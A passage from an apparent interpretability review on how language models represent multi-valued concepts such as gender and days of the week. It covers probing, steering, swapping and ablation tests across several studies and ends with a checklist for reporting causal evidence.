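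*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique, ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each filled with unrelated objects. These also formed simplices, which are the equivalent of triangles for any number of corners. Animal categories formed simplices even when the model's output vectors were random and untrained. Words for joy were perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

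The critique puts much of this down to whitening, a step that rescales the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In a toy model with as many dimensions as words, whitening makes all the word vectors perpendicular and equally long. We can then put any three words a, b and c into an invented category with the vector a + b + c, and

(a + b + c) · (a − b) = a · a − b · b = 0

The category's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors of two of its members, whatever the words mean. Real models have more words than dimensions, so this holds only approximately. But in the Gemma model, with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02.

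Some of the geometry may still be real rather than a side effect of whitening, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces it to which words appear together. Even a real simplex might not be specific to language. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts earlier work in which ordinary classification networks also ended up with their categories at the corners of a simplex. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes the evidence for such geometric hypotheses in general as "suggestive yet partial".

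For reading gender, accuracy on new texts is better evidence than a shape such as a triangle in the activations, because a readout trained on random groups fails on new texts. A researcher can compare a readout that uses one direction with one that uses two, then repeat the comparison with shuffled labels. If the second direction doesn't improve accuracy on new texts, the triangle may well be noise.

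### Days of the week form a circle

The best-known example of values that a line fails to represent is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE features whose vectors pointed in similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and the months in Mistral 7B.

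To read the day, the researchers reduced the activations to their five leading principal components and trained a linear map from these to the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on up to 6 for Sunday. The angle of the output gives the day.

A single number can't separate the days of the week as well as the circle does. Projecting the circle onto its horizontal axis keeps only the cosine, which is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Tilting the axis can give every day a different value, but even at the best tilt, two neighboring days are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 on the circle.

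The circle needs two dimensions, while seven unordered values could need six. Engels and colleagues count the circle as truly multi-dimensional because no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. They don't count a triangle of genders if the model stores it as three separate features, only one of which is active at a time.

The circle also affects the models' answers. The researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the activation to another day's point on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. But a model can have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 problems, compared with 31 for Mistral.

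Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features and found few other such shapes that they could interpret. They don't know why, but they suggest that such shapes may be rare or that their method may have missed some.

### Comparing shapes on MAxBench

Appapogu and colleagues built MAxBench in September 2026 to compare ways of finding concepts with many values. It covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each value, such as "lion", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that word, and the researchers saved the activation just before the word. They then used ten methods to find a direction, a subspace or another shape that represents each concept.

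The benchmark tests these shapes by steering. The researchers sample 30 points from a shape, mix each into the model's activations while it answers an unrelated prompt, and have another model judge the answers. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of AxBench's three steering ratings and a fourth rating for how many different values appear across the answers. A method that produces only lions therefore scores low for animals.

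These are the averages over the concepts for most of the methods:

| Method | Shape | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | One direction | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Direction trained for steering | One direction | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| SAE features | Several directions | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | Local cloud | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
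| Linear probe with several labels | Subspace | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Principal components | Subspace | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Pairwise differences of means | Subspace | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | None | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The subspaces beat the single directions on every model, but their extra dimensions may explain little of this. The researchers centered each subspace on the concept's average activation, while the single directions and SAE features started from zero. The subspaces did consistently worse without this centering. Once they were centered, their scores changed little between 1 and 16 dimensions, so even one direction did fairly well if it passed through the average. On the smallest model, random points around the average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39. On the other three models they scored only 0.31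 to 0.63, so the learned directions do matter there.

The tenth method fits a smooth curve through the averages of ordered values, and the researchers tested it only on days:

| Method, days only | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| SAE features | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise differences of means | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
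| Curve with some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

The curve through all seven days does best on two of the three models. But the last row is the fairer comparison, because the subspace methods also had some days withheld. In that row, the curve beats the pairwise differences only on Gemma. The subspaces may do so well because a flat plane can contain a circle.

MAxBench doesn't measure how accurately a method reads a concept, and AxBench showed that a direction can work well for reading but poorly for steering. None of the six concepts is about people. For three gender labels, MAxBench's results are a reason to try pairwise differences, but not evidence that pairwise differences will read gender better than a trained probe.

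### When one direction is enough

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a case where one direction seems to be enough for a readout. Nabi gave Qwen3-0.6B 200 math problems and 200 factual questions, matched for length, and used the last token's activation to classify each prompt as one or the other. At the best layer, the difference of means was 99.75% accurate, with an AUROC of 1.00. A linear probe on all 1,024 numbers in the activation got the same scores.

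Nabi takes this as evidence that the distinction needs only one dimension, but the experiment can't show whether the model stores it in one dimension or many. A linear probe with two labels also projects activations onto a single direction, given by its weights, however many inputs it receives. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing a direction. The task was also easy, since a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.991. The result suggests that when an attribute has two values and clear cues, a difference of means may work as well as a linear probe.

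It also shows that the best direction is not unique. The cosine similarity between the difference of means and the probe's weights averaged 0.85 across layers, but was only about 0.73 near layer 15, where both were almost perfect classifiers.

Nabi then compared the model with a version that had further reinforcement learning on math problems. Probes trained on the new version were still nearly perfect, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the old ones. A gender direction may change in the same way, so researchers should refit it after further training.

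### Testing whether two senses share a direction

A model may also use different directions for the gender of a pronoun, of the person described and of the user. To find out, a researcher can train a probe on one sense and test it on another. The texts should vary the senses independently, for example by having equal numbers of women and men ask about nurses of each gender. Otherwise a probe for the nurse's gender could seem to read the user's gender just because the two usually match in the texts.

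A readout fitted to one sense can score well on the other even when the two directions differ. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) for a female nurse and (−1, 0) for a male one, and (0.6, 0.8) for a female user and (−0.6, −0.8) for a male one. The two directions have a cosine of 0.6. In balanced chats, the difference of means for the nurse's gender is (2, 0), so a readout along it uses only the first number. If that number also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the readout has an AUROC of 0.95 for the user's gender in chats without a nurse.

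The problem appears in chats where the two genders differ. When a man asks about a female nurse, the first number averages 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and when a woman asks about a male nurse, it averages −0.4. On these chats, the AUROC for the user's gender is 0.13, far below chance, because the nurse's gender affects the readout more than the user's does.

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, ran a test of this kind on a small BERT model that they trained on 508 Dutch books. They fitted a direction to words that are gendered by definition, and it classified words not used in the fitting with over 92% accuracy. They then projected job titles onto this direction, using sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The projection matched the subject's gender far more often when the job fit the stereotype for that gender, and job titles without a female ending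 tended to be classified as male even when the subject was a woman.

Klein and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't update its representation of the job title enough. But the model might store the subject's gender along a direction that their probe doesn't read. A second probe, trained on some of the job titles with the subject's gender as the label and tested on others, would help decide between these explanations. Their cut-off could also explain some of the male readings, though not the whole effect of stereotypes. They labeled every positive projection male and left out the constant that their classifier had learned.

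Directions can also differ between languages. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) used INLP to find 100 gender directions each in English, French and Spanish. To compare English with French, it kept only the English directions, removed the French ones from what was left, and measured how much remained. The gender directions overlapped only partly for every pair of languages. The amount of overlap is uncertain because many of the later INLP directions may have little to do with gender. A probe trained on English still needs a separate test on French.

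In their study of names and writing style, Van Koevering and Field infer that the two cues occupy largely perpendicular parts of the same layer, but they don't report measuring the angle. Their evidence includes probes that read style with about 98% accuracy both among prompts with women's names and among prompts with men's names. Probes could also read style whatever the name if the two directions had a cosine of 0.6. Computing the cosine between the two probes' directions would be a first check, and testing the name probe on prompts that differ only in style would show whether style affects its output.

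## Testing whether the model uses what was read

Even a direction that reads exactly one sense of gender may have no effect on what the model writes. The residual stream carries information forward whether or not a later layer uses it, so a trace of "her" can reach the last layer without affecting the answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal, meaning present in the activations but not causally connected to the output.

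Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which average (0.5, 2) for women and (−0.5, −2) for men, each with a standard deviation of 1. Later layers compute the log-odds of recommending a dress as 2x₁ and do not use x₂. A probe that reads only x₂ classifies 97.7% of users correctly, but changing x₂ never changes a recommendation. Adding the difference of means, (1, 4), to a man's activation raises the log-odds by 2 because it raises x₁ by 1. So adding the difference of means can change the model's recommendations even if the model does not use what the probe reads.

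*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers ranked SAE features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly they affect whether the model answers "True" or "False". Only 2 features were in the top 16 on both lists. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller on statements that the researchers hadn't used for the ranking (12.2% against 8.5%), so features that rank high only for the probe may matter a little.

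### Steering, swapping and ablation

To test whether a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives formulas for steering and ablation, and swapping works similarly. In the table, h is the activation for a man's text, h₂ is the activation for a woman's text, μ is the average activation, and d is a gender direction of length one. The projections onto d are −2 for h, 3 for h₂ and 0.5 for μ.

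| Test | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + 5d | 3 |
| Swapping | h + (d · h₂ − d · h)d | 3 |
| Ablation | h + (d · μ − d · h)d | 0.5 |

Steering shows whether the direction can change the model's answer, and ablation shows whether the answer depends on it. Swapping uses a value that really occurs, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength.

Any large enough change to an activation can alter the model's answer, so each test needs a control that moves the activation equally far in a random direction. Because each activation has 3,584 numbers, moving one 5 units in a random direction typically changes its gender projection by only about 0.08. For ablation, the control should add a random vector as long as the component that ablation removes. Removing the component along a random direction instead usually changes the activation too little, because activations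 vary little along most random directions.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Steering and swapping move answers toward the other gender, ablation shrinks the difference between women and men, and random changes do little | The model uses this direction |
| Steering works but ablation doesn't | The direction can affect answers, but the model may have other copies of the information or normally rely on something else |
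| Random changes have as much effect | The intervention is mostly doing damage |
| Nothing works, but changing the gender in the prompt does | The model probably doesn't use this direction at this layer and token |
| Changing the gender in the prompt does nothing either | This answer doesn't depend on gender, so the test needs a different question |

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a result similar to the first row. Removing one gender direction at one layer of Qwen2-VL-7B, which also takes images, reduced the share of nurses it labeled female to 30%. Adding a female direction produced female answers, and a random change of the same size had neither effect. The remaining 30% may come from gender information in other directions, tokens or layers.

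*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found the pattern in the second row. Pushing activations along a direction for whether the model agreed with a user's request changed most models' replies, but removing the direction left them unchanged. As the refitted probes showed earlier, when removing a direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the attribute.

Successful steering does not erase the original gender either. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), adding a vector made Llama-2-7B prefer words of the target gender in 92.6% of cases. New probes then recovered the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1%, presumably because pushing women's and men's activations in opposite directions makes them easier to tell apart.

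Van Koevering and Field swapped whole activations instead of a single projection. They replaced activations from prompts in the women-associated style with those from matching prompts in the men-associated style, one layer at a time. The next-word probabilities changed most in early layers, especially layer 0. But if the swap covered every token, swapping at layer 0 amounts to replacing the prompt, so the change there shows only that the model responds to its input.

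### Choosing the strength and the direction

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make models mention topics such as coffee and yoga. Their probes were 100% accurate on test data, but needed large pushes before the topic appeared in the text. At the highest strengths, every method produced repetitive nonsense. With the logit lens's direction, Gemma 2 2B repeated "Yoga" as both a song title and its artist, which a keyword test would count as a success. With the probe's direction, it repeated "the one and only" and never mentioned yoga. Too strong a push can therefore make a direction look more or less effective than it is.

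It is safer to start with pushes no larger than the gap between the average activations for women and men, and to read the model's answers. Reports should also give the size of a push relative to the typical length of an activation. Weak pushes may have no clear effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), pushes of up to 8.6% of the typical length had no consistent effect, but the model had given no truthful answers to begin with, so the test could only have detected an increase in them.

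Two pushes of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) therefore adjusted the pushes so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They tested a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, from a near-optimal linear probe to the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference of means as the directions that read the concept best.

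Probes can also be trained for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts them to directions along which changes affect the output. This improved steering substantially and lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. If pushing along an ordinary probe's weights has no effect, the researcher should try one of these alternatives before concluding that the model doesn't use gender.

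### Correcting a stereotyped guess

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes to track what models infer about a user, then tried to correct those inferences by steering. They simulated 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, covering gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. The probes could also return "no information". The researchers read them after the introduction and after one, three and six more rounds.

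When users didn't state their group, topics stereotypically associated with a group, such as women or men, moved the readings toward that group. In one of the largest shifts, the race probe on Gemma returned "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations after stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones.

The models rarely revealed these guesses when asked directly. They named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my gender?" Indirect requests, such as for book recommendations or a story, revealed more. Topics that clashed with a user's stated gender made Gemma mention the stereotyped gender in 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more of its answers to these requests.

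The researchers then steered toward the stated group by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for that group, the same method used for the chatbot dashboard. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the most probable in more than 77% of cases, and in 100% of cases for many groups. The answers also mentioned that group more often. When the multiple was too large, the answer was just the group's name.

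The main results don't include a random push of the same size for comparison. The pushes toward different groups partly address this, because each one favored its own group, which general damage to the model wouldn't do. But adding "male" could also override a stereotype that reaches the answer by another route, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe's direction carried the stereotype. A better test is steering the model toward "no information" when the user's group isn't stated. This failed, as answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

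### Faithful to the surveys but little used

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compares what Mistral-7B represents about demographic groups with how those groups answer Pew surveys in the US. It covers 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Gender isn't among the attributes, but the design would work for it.

The groups' opinions are readable in a limited sense. The predictions of a linear probe on one part of the model were 21–31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own answers were. However, a baseline that ignored the group and averaged other groups' answers to the same question did even better, so the probe had learned more about the questions than about the groups.

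To test whether the model represents the groups faithfully, Robbani measured how much each pair of groups differs in the surveys and in the activations, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. The activations came from the residual stream and from individual attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention step. Each of Mistral's 1,024 heads outputs 128 numbers. Robbani picked the best head and the best layer using prompts with three wordings, then scored them on a fourth wording.

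To test whether the model uses the information read from its activations, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in layer 11, at the token that states the group's identity, with those from another group's prompt. Robbani then checked whether the model's answers moved toward the other group's real survey answers, using the same swap at a random layer as a control.

| Groups defined by | Best head | Best residual layer | Swap at layer 11 (p-value) |
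|---|---|---|---|
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.022 |
| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The heads were more faithful than the residual stream in every row, though only barely for education and income. This is probably because the residual stream adds up the outputs of all the heads, which dilutes a signal in one of them. Random 128-number projections of the residual stream did about as poorly as the full stream, so the heads' smaller size doesn't explain their advantage.

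Faithfulness didn't predict use. After correcting for 12 tests, only race and ideology showed a clear effect, and the best head was the second least faithful. The other results are weak evidence against use, because even changing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their average error, which left very little for a swap to change. The model may also hold the same information in several layers, so changing one layer might have little effect.

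Swapping a single head sometimes moved answers in the wrong direction. One head in layer 11 was significantly faithful for all six kinds of group. But for race and religion, swapping it left answers further from the other group's real answers than swapping a random head did, in all 12 pairs of groups. When Robbani shuffled the 128 numbers before inserting them, the answers changed twice as much but in no consistent direction, so damage alone doesn't explain the shift. Amplifying the 32-head swap fivefold also moved answers in the wrong direction for all three kinds of group tested.

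### From a hobby to a gender field

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B infers gender from a hobby. In one example, the user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for the information box of a hypothetical Wikipedia biography. The researchers wrote the answer up to the gender field, and the model filled in "Male".

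They then estimated how much each neuron contributed. A neuron here is a single unit in the small network that processes each token in a layer. Its contribution is

v × ∂m/∂v

where v is the neuron's activation and m is the total score of the five most likely next words. To calculate the gradient, they replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 contributes 0.6, or 1% of a total score of 60.

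For each gender, they looked for neurons whose contributions separated its examples from the rest. A neuron in layer 24, described as responding to gender markers, separated men perfectly, contributing 5.2% on average for men and 1.0% for everyone else. A neuron in layer 18, described as responding to gender identity and pronouns, separated non-binary users with an AUROC of 0.999. The best neuron for women had an AUROC of 0.902.

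These scores don't show that a neuron is specific to gender. The list for non-binary users includes seven neurons that the researchers had excluded from their other circuits because they are active on every prompt. One of them almost always contributed less for non-binary users, so its AUROC was 0.005, which separates the groups as well as 0.995 would.

The contributions are also only estimates, since the researchers didn't steer the gender neurons. They did steer neurons in a task about state capitals, and changing one neuron's activation could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. To test gender the same way, one could set the layer-24 neuron to zero, check whether the model still fills in "Male", and repeat with random neurons. Even a positive result would apply only to filling in a gender field, where the model has to name a gender. The researchers also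 found that the model doesn't store its inferences about the user at a fixed token, so it isn't obvious where to intervene in an ordinary chat.

### How to report a readout with its causal evidence

1. Name the model, layer and token, and say whose gender the readout is for. Give its score on new texts next to the text-only baseline.
2. Choose an answer that might depend on gender, change the gender in the prompt, and report how much the answer changes. This is roughly the largest effect to expect from a swap.
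3. Steer in both directions at several strengths, using both the probe's weights and the difference of means. Give the size of each push relative to the gap between women and men.
4. Swap projections between matched texts, then ablate the direction. Report the score of a new probe after the ablation.
5. Repeat each test with about 20 random directions of the same size and report the range, since a single random direction may be unusual.
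6. Report how many answers still make sense, and how much the same push changes predictions on unrelated text.
7. Average the results for each pair of texts before testing significance. Robbani had 240 results for each kind of group but only 12 pairs, and treating all 240 as independent made the p-values several times too small.

In an example with invented numbers, a probe at the end of the user's message has an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.71 for a text classifier. Changing the user's gender in the prompt changes 30% of clothing recommendations. Swapping the projection onto the probe's direction changes 18%, compared with 0–2% for random directions, and 98% of the answers still make sense. Ablating the probe's direction reduces the difference between women's and men's recommendations by a third. These results would support the claim that the model uses this direction when it recommends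 clothes, and suggest that it also gets information about gender from elsewhere.
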